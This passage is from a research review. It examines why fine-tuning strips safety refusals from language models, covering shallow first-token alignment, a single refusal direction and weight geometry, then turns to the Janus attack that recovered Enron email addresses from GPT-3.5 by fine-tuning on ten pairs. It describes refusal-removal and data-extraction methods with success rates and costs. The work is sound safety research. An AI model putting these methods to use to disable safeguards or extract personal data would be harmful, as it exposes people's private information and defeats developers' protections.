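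A different experiment gives the best evidence that the content of the data matters at all. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones a small Llama model had written itself. They then fine-tuned that model on its own answers, with the same procedure as before and five random seeds. The model ended up only slightly more harmful than before fine-tuning, and far less harmful than after training on the datasets' original answers. After the first epoch on the Dolly questions, it was even a little safer than before. If fine-tuning alone destroyed refusals, changing the answers should have made no difference.

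This fits the fine-tuning objective. A model usually gives a fairly high probability to answers it wrote itself, so they add little to the loss and training on them changes the weights less. Answers in an unfamiliar style or format require larger changes, even when the subject is familiar. Fraser and colleagues ran this test on one model with a billion weights, and the test would be worth repeating on larger models.

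### Training settings and prompts

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on both the data and training settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps, and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The same 100 Alpaca examples left Llama 3.1 with an attack success rate of 75.4% or 2.4%, depending on how Guo and colleagues trained it. Switching between ordinary datasets never changed the rate by nearly as much in these studies. For small datasets, settings probably explain more of the variation between published results than the choice of data.

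Training can remove refusals even when it isn't reckless. Qi and colleagues saw a clear loss of refusals in Llama 2 under the recommended settings, and the smallest Gemma model became more compliant under the milder settings that Hawkins and colleagues tried.

The number of training epochs has no consistent effect on safety, so a developer can't assume that stopping early is safer. Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harm after five epochs than after one. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness in their open models either kept rising or stayed at its new level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first two epochs and then recovered, which they could not explain.

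A smaller complication is that harmfulness rates depend on the system prompt. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% on the same requests, depending on which of three system prompts Qi and colleagues used. They kept the prompt constant within each comparison, but different prompts could distort comparisons between studies, and could matter a great deal to a developer who changes the prompt after testing. Lyu and colleagues argued in 2024 that prompt templates are crucial to keeping a fine-tuned model aligned, and they also found that Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe after training on school mathematics.

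Customers of a closed service control few of these settings, and the provider may intervene without telling them. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on both Alpaca and Dolly, and its harmfulness score fell below the original model's. The team found a reference to a safety evaluation in the training log and concluded that OpenAI had probably added protections. OpenAI also warned them during testing that their account had produced political campaign material, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench includes requests for it. They dropped those ten questions and continued testing. The 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are therefore a poor guide to what later OpenAI customers would have seen, although the 2025 experiment can't show what the fine-tuning alone would have done.

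### How much depends on the test

The same model can get different safety scores each time it is tested, because chatbots normally choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench five times on the same models at a typical temperature, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a rebuke in one run and racist insults in another. A higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

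The choice of requests can change the results much more. Guo and colleagues repeated part of their study with StrongREJECT requests. The chat model with no extra safety training already complied with about 55% of them, compared with 6% or 7% of the requests in the main test. The version trained on 10,000 extra refusals complied with about 10% before fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples and 53% after it. Fine-tuning again removed many of this version's refusals, but left it no worse than the chat model without extra safety training, whereas on the main test it was far worse.

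Vishnubhotla and colleagues offer the strongest challenge to the idea that benign fine-tuning is generally dangerous. They object that researchers often pick training settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would pick whatever works best for the task. They trained four models with LoRA on four tasks with checkable answers, tried several settings for each, and kept the most accurate version. They used Llama Guard to judge the models' answers to 1,840 harmful requests from several public collections.

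Of the 16 resulting models, 11 were more harmful than the originals and five were less harmful. Eight of the 11 increases were smaller than three percentage points. The two largest were in Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, and Llama Guard classifies single-letter replies unreliably. The other increase, from 9.4% to 17.1% harmful replies, was in a small Llama model trained on yes-or-no questions, which can cause the same problem. Training on school mathematics cut one Qwen model's rate from 27.0% to 8.5%.

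These results are reassuring for developers who use LoRA on a narrow task and choose their settings by accuracy. But they depend on a judge that checks for harmful content, and a model can comply with a bad request without producing much harmful content. When the team trained models on Alpaca and measured both compliance and harmfulness, compliance was generally higher. In the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

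The gap between judges may help explain a disagreement between studies. Fraser and colleagues, who share three authors with this study, trained a Llama model of the same size on Dolly and found that it complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests after four epochs. No Llama model of that size exceeded 18% in the results for the four checkable tasks. Results for larger models also conflict. With LoRA, Llama 3.1 reached an attack success rate of 44.8% after Guo and colleagues trained it on 5,000 Alpaca examples, but a harmfulness rate of only 6.9% after Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The studies differ in their data, settings, requests and judges, so we can't tell from their results which of these caused the disagreement.

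## Why refusals are easily lost

The studies disagree about how much damage ordinary data do, but many show refusals disappearing after very little training while most other skills survive. Some proposed explanations concern what the training objective leaves out, and others concern the part of the model that changes. Testing these explanations usually requires access to a model's internal calculations, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with about one to eight billion weights.

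### Forgetting, and the pull towards helpfulness

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network trained on something new loses behaviour it learned earlier. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning, with safety alignment as the first task and the customer's data as the second. The developer wants the loss on the safety data to stay about as low as it was before fine-tuning, but the standard objective does nothing to keep it low.

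If this is right, the order of training should matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety fell more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Other skills should fade along with the refusals, especially after long training. This fits the larger runs by Guo and colleagues, in which training on 5,000 ordinary examples lowered general exam scores as well as safety. They attribute that decline to forgetting.

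Forgetting doesn't easily explain why a model loses its refusals so quickly, or why it loses them before its other abilities. In 2023, fine-tuning removed most of GPT-4's refusals but almost none of its general ability. One possible explanation is that the loss is inherently sudden. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier work by Peng and colleagues on "safety basins", regions of weight space in which a model stays safe until its weights cross the edge, where safety collapses.

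Training on ordinary instructions may also weaken refusals. *DataShield* cites a proposal by Wei and colleagues that safety breaks down mainly because following instructions and staying safe are conflicting objectives. An ordinary instruction dataset contains thousands of requests, and nearly all of the answers comply, so training on it could make the model more likely to comply in general.

This idea predicts that the examples that conflict most with safety will do the most damage. Guo and colleagues' selection experiment supports this only in part, since even the least conflicting examples removed many refusals. Fraser and colleagues' experiment with self-written answers is harder to reconcile with the idea, because those answers also complied with ordinary instructions but did little damage.

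### The first few tokens

Safety training may be easy to undo because it changes so little of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. In their account, once a harmful answer has started, the rest is about as likely as it was before the safety training.

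Refusals in the models studied were highly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful test requests. When the researchers made the pre-trained version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pre-trained model can continue a refusal sensibly because it has seen such text before, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the model likely to begin with a refusal.

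To see whether real safety training works this way, the team compared aligned and pre-trained models token by token over a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Standard training does little to teach a model to refuse later in an answer. People who write training examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would earn a penalty.

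A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one token. Suppose a model can start its reply to a harmful request with token A, which leads into a refusal, or token B, which leads into an answer. Replies that start with A turn out harmful 1% of the time, and replies that start with B do so 95% of the time. The model gives A a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.45, and it always picks the likelier token, so 1% of its replies are harmful. Fine-tuning then shifts the probabilities by 0.10, to 0.45 and 0.55. The model now starts with B and 95% of its replies are harmful, although nothing after the first token has changed. (If the model drew its first token at random according to the probabilities, the harmful share would rise only from 43% to 53%.)

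An aligned model is usually more confident than that. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.01. If a training example's answer starts with B, the loss on that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. A later token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.95 adds only about 0.05. The objective therefore pushes hardest on the token that decides the reply.

In an experiment that trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradient were largest for the first few tokens, and those tokens' probabilities moved furthest from the aligned model's. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

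If the first tokens are decisive, keeping their probabilities close to the original values should protect the refusals. With such a constraint, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The same explanation implies that safety training extending beyond the first tokens should be harder to remove, but the evidence for this is weaker. Qi and colleagues taught Llama to return to a refusal even after a harmful beginning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data then did less damage to the model's safety, but harmful fine-tuning could still break it.

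Changing the training method can make safety training less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training done in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

The account is less complete for ordinary data. Training on a question about yoga changes how the model begins an answer about yoga, but this shouldn't affect the first token of a reply about explosives unless the two replies depend on something shared inside the model.

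### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then taking the difference between the averages.

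They then altered the activations while the model was answering. When they erased this direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, and a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A single direction produced both effects in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Because the researchers changed the activations instead of only observing them, these results are strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

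A shared direction would explain why training on one subject affects refusals on many others, and refusals should weaken when training disturbs that direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested this in three models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They trained the models for ten epochs on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, recalculating the refusal direction during training. It moved steadily away from its starting point, with the sharpest change in the first epoch and strong changes in the layers near the output.

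A penalty that limited movement along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which suggests that the drift causes some of that loss. But stronger penalties also reduced what the models gained from the task, so part of the protection may come from changing the model less overall.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found similar changes in Llama 3.1 after training on only ten harmful examples. As the attack success rate rose, harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less and less, and the directions moved. They conclude that generic catastrophic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusals, but their measurements don't rule it out, because a network that was forgetting how to refuse could show the same drift.

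Refusal seems to depend on more than one direction within a small part of the model's activation space. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Steering the model along these directions still produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

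### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that has lost its refusals might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, researchers check whether the model's activations differ systematically between the two kinds of request. In this sense, a model "recognises" harm if they do.

Even before fine-tuning, a model's recognition of harm is at least partly separate from its refusal. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, just after it. Chua, Wu and colleagues confirmed the separation in *HARC* (2026) while studying prompts that get past refusals. Llama 3.1's activations registered harmful content as the model wrote it, even when they had not registered the request as harmful.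 *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful response gets longer.

*DataShield* extends the question to fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers defined two directions in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one for the perception of harm and another for compliance, the latter based on the difference between complying and refusing answers to the same prompts. When they gave the model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, the compliance score rose considerably from the middle layers on, while the harm score barely changed. Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separate in a simplified map of the activations. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning leaves the perception of harm intact and makes the model more compliant.

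The evidence that compliance rose is stronger than the evidence that the model still recognized harmful requests, because the researchers measured compliance at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary and subject, so their activations could stay separate even if the model no longer represented harm in any useful way.

*DataShield* finds its harm and compliance directions nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, but Chua and colleagues find harm and refusal closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The two teams define their directions differently and use different tokens, which may explain the disagreement.

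Guo and colleagues try to locate where recognizing harm stops leading to refusal. They describe refusal as routing, in which late layers connect the internal signs of harm to a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts that connection. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, then subtracted the best score for a compliant opening from the best score for a refusing one. In a safety-trained Llama 3.1, the difference became positive near the output, so the model refused. After training on 100 ordinary examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

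The team then replaced activations in the fine-tuned model with those of the safety-trained model for the same request. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal, but a high figure is expected there because the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next token. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Replacing activations there restored less of the margin, which suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model were pushing the reply back towards compliance.

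The researchers also tested whether refusals are more fragile than other things a model learns late in its training. They trained some copies of the model on science questions (SciQ) and others on news articles (MUSE-News), then trained every copy on 100 general instructions from Alpaca. The table compares these copies with ones that had received 256 extra refusal examples.

| Measure | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, after |
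|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ accuracy | 90.9% | 77.4% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| MUSE-News score | 46.2 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |

A test score and an attack success rate are different kinds of measure, and Llama also forgot a considerable amount of science, losing 13.5 points. But the gap is wide in both models and is the best direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning harms refusals more than other recently learned behaviour.

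If fine-tuning only disrupts the route to a refusal, a little training should repair it, and ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase, without any retraining, cut the rate from 85.7% to about 35% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to about 2% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations survived. But the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma showed that the same method works on a pre-trained model with no safety training, so we can't use it to determine whether the original safety training is still there. The quick recovery from ten examples is better evidence that it is, although those examples may have taught the model to refuse from scratch.

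### The geometry of the weights

This does not explain why training on mathematics would change the weights that matter for refusal. If only a few directions in a model's billions of dimensions of weight space affect safety, an unrelated update should mostly miss them. For a random update in n dimensions, the expected share of its squared length that falls within d chosen dimensions is d/n. With a thousand sensitive dimensions out of eight billion, that is about one part in eight million.

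Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance fails because the path of training bends. An update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them. Their theory describes this with four quantities:

- θ* is the set of weights of the aligned model, and g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there.
- ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move.
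- F is the Fisher information matrix for a safety behaviour. It measures how strongly the model's answers change when the weights move in each direction.
- P is the projection onto the d most sensitive directions, and picks out the part of any movement that lies along them.

The Alignment Instability Condition holds when three things are true together. Sensitivity must be concentrated, so that F is at least λ in each of the d directions and nearly zero elsewhere. The initial gradient must almost miss those directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for some small ε. Finally, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path towards them:

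‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The derivation starts with the cost of moving. The theory assumes that the aligned model's answers already match the ideal ones exactly, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. At such an optimum the slope is zero, so the damage from a small movement Δθ depends on its square:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, with an error of order ‖Δθ‖³

Next comes the path. Springer and colleagues replace separate gradient steps with a smooth flow in which the weights always move along −g. After a short time t,

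θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + an error of order t³

The first term, the initial direction of travel, contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions because Pg is nearly zero. The curvature condition implies that the second term, the bend, contributes at least (γ/2)t² after F^½ weights it by sensitivity. The damage formula squares this movement, so the damage is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply this estimate by 16, so safety could appear stable at first and then drop quickly.

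The proof has a gap at this last step. The formula for damage has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³. The weights have moved a distance of order t, so the error is of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the whole t⁴ effect. The fourth-power law therefore doesn't follow from the argument as written, though an extra assumption about the error term might repair the proof.

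The experiments also don't test the central claim. Springer and colleagues confirmed in two small models that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, but they didn't measure the curvature condition because it would take too much computation. Instead they calculated how far the weight changes from seven datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap mostly separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not reliably with LoRA. Even where it works, the overlap describes only the final weight changes, so it can't show that they started at right angles to the sensitive directions and then turned toward them.

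Asif and Amiri provide the closest evidence of bending. They found that the share of each update lying along refusal directions rose sharply during training. However, they measured activations instead of weights, and they used harmful examples, which may push against refusals from the start.

The paper calls degradation "structurally inevitable" when its condition holds, and says that all the fine-tuning in its experiments increased harmfulness. But in two of its runs, harmfulness did not measurably change. The Llama model scored 1.11 on a five-point harmfulness scale before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

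Guo and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the theory. The researchers also found sensitivity concentrated in few directions, but safety training had reduced its strength by a factor of about 100 in most layers, which should make the bend less damaging. Sensitivity rose again only after fine-tuning, by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. However, their measure uses the gradient of the model's refusals, which shrinks as refusals become more probable. Some of the reduction may just reflect successful safety training, and some of the later rise may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause.

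### Whether the explanations compete

The explanations are mostly compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. The fine-tuning objective does not protect old behaviour. Training on new answers changes the model's activations, including those that control refusal, and the late layers make a compliant first token more likely. The model then continues from that token much as it would have before its safety training. The geometric theory may explain why the weights move in a harmful direction at all.

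Researchers disagree about whether refusals fade like any other skill. The amount of training seems to matter. Fine-tuning on 100 examples weakened refusals far more than knowledge of science or news. With 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning also sharply lowered general exam scores, so forgetting explains more of the damage in that case.

There are also simpler explanations than the geometric theory for how the damage begins. If the first gradient step already points along the sensitive directions, the training path doesn't need to bend toward them. Springer and colleagues recognise this case and treat it separately. A direct push is the more natural explanation for harmful data, because six steps were enough to remove most of Llama 2's refusals and the early gradients on the first tokens are large. Bending is more plausible for ordinary data, but nobody has yet shown that it happens.

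### Whether alignment is superficial

People often conclude from the ten-example experiments that alignment is superficial. Their premise, that a few examples can remove refusals, is well supported for harmful data but holds for ordinary data only under some training settings.

The next step in the argument is that so few examples cannot have taught the model its harmful knowledge, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The 2023 experiment with ten obedience examples supports this step well.

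Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model a lot, because each gradient step can alter billions of weights. The ease of removing refusals therefore doesn't show that the change to the model was small. The 100 ordinary examples that removed most of Llama 3.1's refusals also damaged its general ability. A behaviour that many parts of the model support can fail easily if everything passes through one vulnerable stage, which is how Guo and colleagues describe refusal.

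Studies of models' internals provide better evidence that safety training is superficial. Its effects are concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, and changing a model's activations along a single direction can turn refusals on or off. These findings show that refusal depends on a narrow mechanism. They don't rule out that safety training taught the model more than this, and evidence that models still recognize harm after fine-tuning tentatively suggests that it did.

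The conclusion that alignment is superficial also goes beyond the evidence. These experiments concern refusals, mostly in small open models with standard safety training, and staged preference training has already produced suppression that extends further into the answer. It is reasonable to conclude from the results that current refusal training is often shallow. The broader claim would need evidence about other aligned behaviour, such as honesty, and about training methods that these studies did not test.

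## Recovering personal data from GPT-3.5 with ten examples

Fine-tuned models that stopped refusing answered questions about malware and fraud using what they had learned in pre-training. Pre-training text also contains people's names, addresses and phone numbers, so fine-tuning might expose those too. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. Two months later, *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reported training it on the names and email addresses of ten people. The model then gave the correct email address for 699 out of 1,000 other people.

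All of these people appear in the Enron corpus, which contains about 500,000 emails from employees of the US energy company Enron. A federal regulator made the emails public, and the researchers chose them partly because using them would not expose anyone further.

Chen and colleagues treat linking a name to an email address as a general task. A model trained on millions of web pages and emails gets some practice at this task but far more at others, and later training weakens the skill. Developers might welcome this catastrophic forgetting because it seems to protect the people in the training data. The researchers suspected that much of the knowledge remains in the model. If so, training on a few known pairs should restore the skill and let the model recall pairs that aren't in the new training data. An attacker would need a handful of real addresses, perhaps from social media, but not the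 target's address.

### The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo

The researchers measured how often the model answered without refusing, how often its answer contained an email address, and how often that address was correct. They compared fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, some of which included five real names and email addresses as examples. The figures come from the revised version of the study, which Chen and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in 2024.

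| Method | Did not refuse | Gave an address | Gave the correct address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 pairs | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 pairs | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 100% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompt with example pairs | 100% | 99.2% | 0% |

More training data did not help. The first version of the study reports 69.5% for 300 pairs, almost the same as for ten. The choice of pairs may matter more. A simpler form of the method, run five times with ten different pairs each time, recovered 557 addresses on average and 650 at best. Each run cost about 20 cents.

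### Bypassing a refusal and recalling a fact

The jailbroken model stopped refusing and produced an address for most of the names, but every address was wrong. Removing refusals lets a model attempt an answer, but it doesn't give the model access to facts it never learned or can no longer retrieve. Without that access, the model tends to make something up.

A model that refuses to give someone's home address may still have memorised it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reports that several recent chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, refused at least initially to provide a person's home address, while Grok evidently did not.

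Some of the test requests used to calculate harmfulness rates in fine-tuning studies ask for private information. A judge that reads only the answer can't tell a real address from an invented one, so these rates don't show how much real data a model leaks. Measuring that requires a list of correct answers to check against.

However, the zeros in the table probably exaggerate the difference between jailbreaking and fine-tuning. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) had already obtained up to 52 of 88 enron.com addresses by prompting alone, though none of 100 Enron-corpus addresses at other domains. OpenAI had blocked one of their prompts by the time Chen and colleagues tried it. The first version of the Janus study also gives conflicting counts of the correct addresses obtained by its own jailbreaks, zero in one place and 29 in another.

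Jailbreaking with example pairs recovered no addresses, which is especially odd because GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, recovered up to 18% of the Enron addresses when its prompt included a few examples. GPT-3.5 should have been able to copy the same pattern. Chen and colleagues note that the jailbroken model mostly gave addresses at domains other than enron.com, but they don't explain why the examples failed to correct this.

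### A simulation with GPT-2

OpenAI does not release GPT-3.5's weights, so the researchers used versions of GPT-2 to study what happens inside a model. They first trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails until it had learned them, then on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it could no longer link names to addresses. Finally, they fine-tuned it on a small sample of the original name-address pairs and tested it on the rest.

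To compare the model's activations at these stages, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Let X and Y be the activations of one layer in two versions of the model, with a row for each input and the average of each column subtracted. In its simplest form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement relative to each other in both versions, even if the whole arrangement has rotated, and 0 if the two arrangements have nothing in common.

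After training on WikiText, the smallest GPT-2 could no longer answer correctly, but its activations still resembled those of the model that could. The resemblance weakened from the earlier layers towards the output. Fine-tuning on only 0.1% of the pairs then raised the similarity in every layer, almost to its original level. The researchers measured this on pairs left out of the fine-tuning, so the model wasn't just relearning the same addresses.

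This is reasonable evidence that forgetting was incomplete in GPT-2, but CKA compares the overall arrangement of activations, so a high value doesn't show that any particular address is still retrievable.

The simulation also favors the idea, because GPT-2 had learned the emails thoroughly and forgotten them only recently. Similarity fell slightly as WikiText grew to about a fifth of the Enron data, then levelled off. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that further training would change little. But GPT-3.5 was pre-trained on far more unrelated text and then went through safety training, which the simulation leaves out.

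In another test, after GPT-2 had forgotten the email addresses, the team fine-tuned it on pairs it had once learned, real pairs it had never seen, or random strings. The once-learned pairs restored the original activations best. If fine-tuning had merely taught the model what an email address looks like, the unseen pairs should have worked equally well. But the team reports only similarity scores for this comparison. Counting the addresses recovered after training on unseen pairs would have been a much more direct test.

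### Why a few pairs might revive the others

Several later studies support the view that apparent forgetting can be reversed. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model performs worse on an old task after new training, it has often lost its alignment with that task rather than the knowledge behind it. They call this spurious forgetting, and brief training on a few old examples can undo it.

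Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism. In their simplified model, each fact has a key, which represents its subject, such as a person's name. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all the keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on a new fact b also moves the model's internal representation of an old fact a, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so that overlap is close to α for every pair of facts. The representation hₐ of an old fact therefore changes at a rate of approximately

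−α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Nothing in this expression depends on which old fact it is. All the old facts shift together, so the model starts to favour the new answers, but the old facts keep their positions relative to each other. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly, and these do cause lasting loss.

A pre-trained language model could recall the old facts again after Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each of its weight updates. Their account also fits the GPT-2 simulation. CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing two models, so a shift that every fact shares would barely lower the score.

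*Physics of Language Models* (2023) addresses the other half of the Janus idea, that fine-tuning on questions about some people can help extract facts about others. It describes models trained on biographies, fine-tuned on questions about some of the people, and tested on the rest. Success depended strongly on whether the pre-training data had presented the same facts in varied forms. An address that appears in many different emails should therefore be easier to extract than one that appears once.

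Overlapping text may have a similar effect. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined why later training makes a model output some email addresses and not others when their owners share a first name. The addresses that the model output tended to share more short sequences of text with the later data.

These studies make it plausible that fine-tuning on ten pairs could recover forgotten addresses. They don't show that this happened in GPT-3.5, and the Enron addresses are poorly suited to testing whether it did.

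### How many addresses the model could have guessed

Most Enron employees had an email address of the form firstname.lastname@enron.com, so a person or language model that has seen a few examples can guess another employee's address.

This objection predates the Janus study. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, excluded enron.com addresses because their pattern would have made the analysis meaningless. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used the same filter. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data include the Enron corpus, on the remaining 3,238 addresses. When they supplied the domain and five example pairs, the best model got 1,200 right. A simple rule that built addresses from names got 1,517 right without using any memorized data. Only 17 of the model's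 1,200 correct answers departed from a standard pattern.

Chen and colleagues were aware of the problem, and the first version of their study includes a separate GPT-3.5 test on people whose addresses were not at enron.com. After fine-tuning on 100 such pairs, the model gave the correct address 1.9% of the time, and after 300 pairs, 2.1%. The revised 2024 version drops these figures and gives no such breakdown for GPT-3.5, so anyone who reads only that version will see the 69.9% figure without its most important qualification.

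A rough calculation shows how much of the 699 depends on the company's own addresses. The first version says that over 75% of the addresses in the dataset are at enron.com. In a random sample of 1,000, that would be about 750. If the model got 2% of the other 250 right, or five people, it must have been right about 694 of the 750, which is 93%. (The study's own counts imply that only 67% of the addresses are at enron.com. In that case, even a perfect score on them would leave the total slightly short of 699.)

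The model got nearly every address right at one company and almost none elsewhere, which is what guessing would produce. Memorisation could also explain some of this contrast, because employees' addresses recur throughout the corpus and a model memorises repeated text more easily. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test the enron.com addresses that break the usual pattern, or ask about invented employees and see whether the model confidently constructs addresses for them too.

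Other results from the study are also consistent with guessing. The larger of two middle-sized GPT-2 models recovered 15.47% of the Enron addresses after training on a single pair and 30.61% after ten, and more pairs helped little. Training on one pair can't restore memories of thousands of individual people. It might revive the model's general ability to recall addresses, but it can certainly teach the model an email domain and an address format.

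The team also varied how many of the fine-tuning addresses were at yahoo.com. In the revised version of the paper, a model fine-tuned only on yahoo.com addresses gave a yahoo.com address nearly 90% of the time, which suggests that the model copies much of its answer from the examples. This result reverses the first version's conclusion that the domains in the fine-tuning data make little difference.

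Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, turned the objection into a general test. For a prompt p and a piece of personal data s, they measure how much of s the prompt already contains:

cue overlap = length of the longest stretch of text common to s and p ÷ length of s

Luo and colleagues count a correct answer as evidence of memorisation only if this overlap is low. Under that condition, nearly all the apparent leaks disappeared in three multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights, across 32 languages. When the prompt gave only a person's details and not the surrounding text, about 80% of the email addresses that the models recovered were at gmail.com, and the part before the @ sign was usually just the person's name. When the prompt contained strong cues, the models also assigned similar probabilities to addresses that were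 in their training data and addresses that weren't. These results show that a study can easily mistake a guess for memorised data, but Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so they can't rule out that it recovers data the models did memorise.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 100 Enron pairs through a Microsoft service. The model gave an email address for 98.2% of the names, but none was correct. They suggest that Meta had excluded the Enron corpus from the training data, since it had tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information. That would explain why the model hadn't memorized the addresses, but the lack of correct guesses is harder to explain. A hundred examples should have been enough to teach it the enron.com pattern, and guesses based on that pattern would often have been right. Either the fine-tuning failed to teach the model the pattern, or something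 else went wrong in the test.

### What guessing cannot explain

The GPT-2 experiments include data that can't be inferred from a name. This table gives the results for the largest version, GPT-2 XL, after fine-tuning on 30 pairs. The counts are approximate because they were calculated from the reported percentages.

| Data to recover | Pairs tested | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
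| All Enron addresses | 10,097 | 11 (0.11%) | 3,553 (35.19%) |
| Enron-corpus addresses at other domains | 3,283 | 6 (0.19%) | 122 (3.71%) |
| Places linked to people in European human rights cases | 4,518 | 10 (0.22%) | 278 (6.16%) |
| Social security numbers | 1,618 | 1 (0.06%) | 34 (2.08%) |

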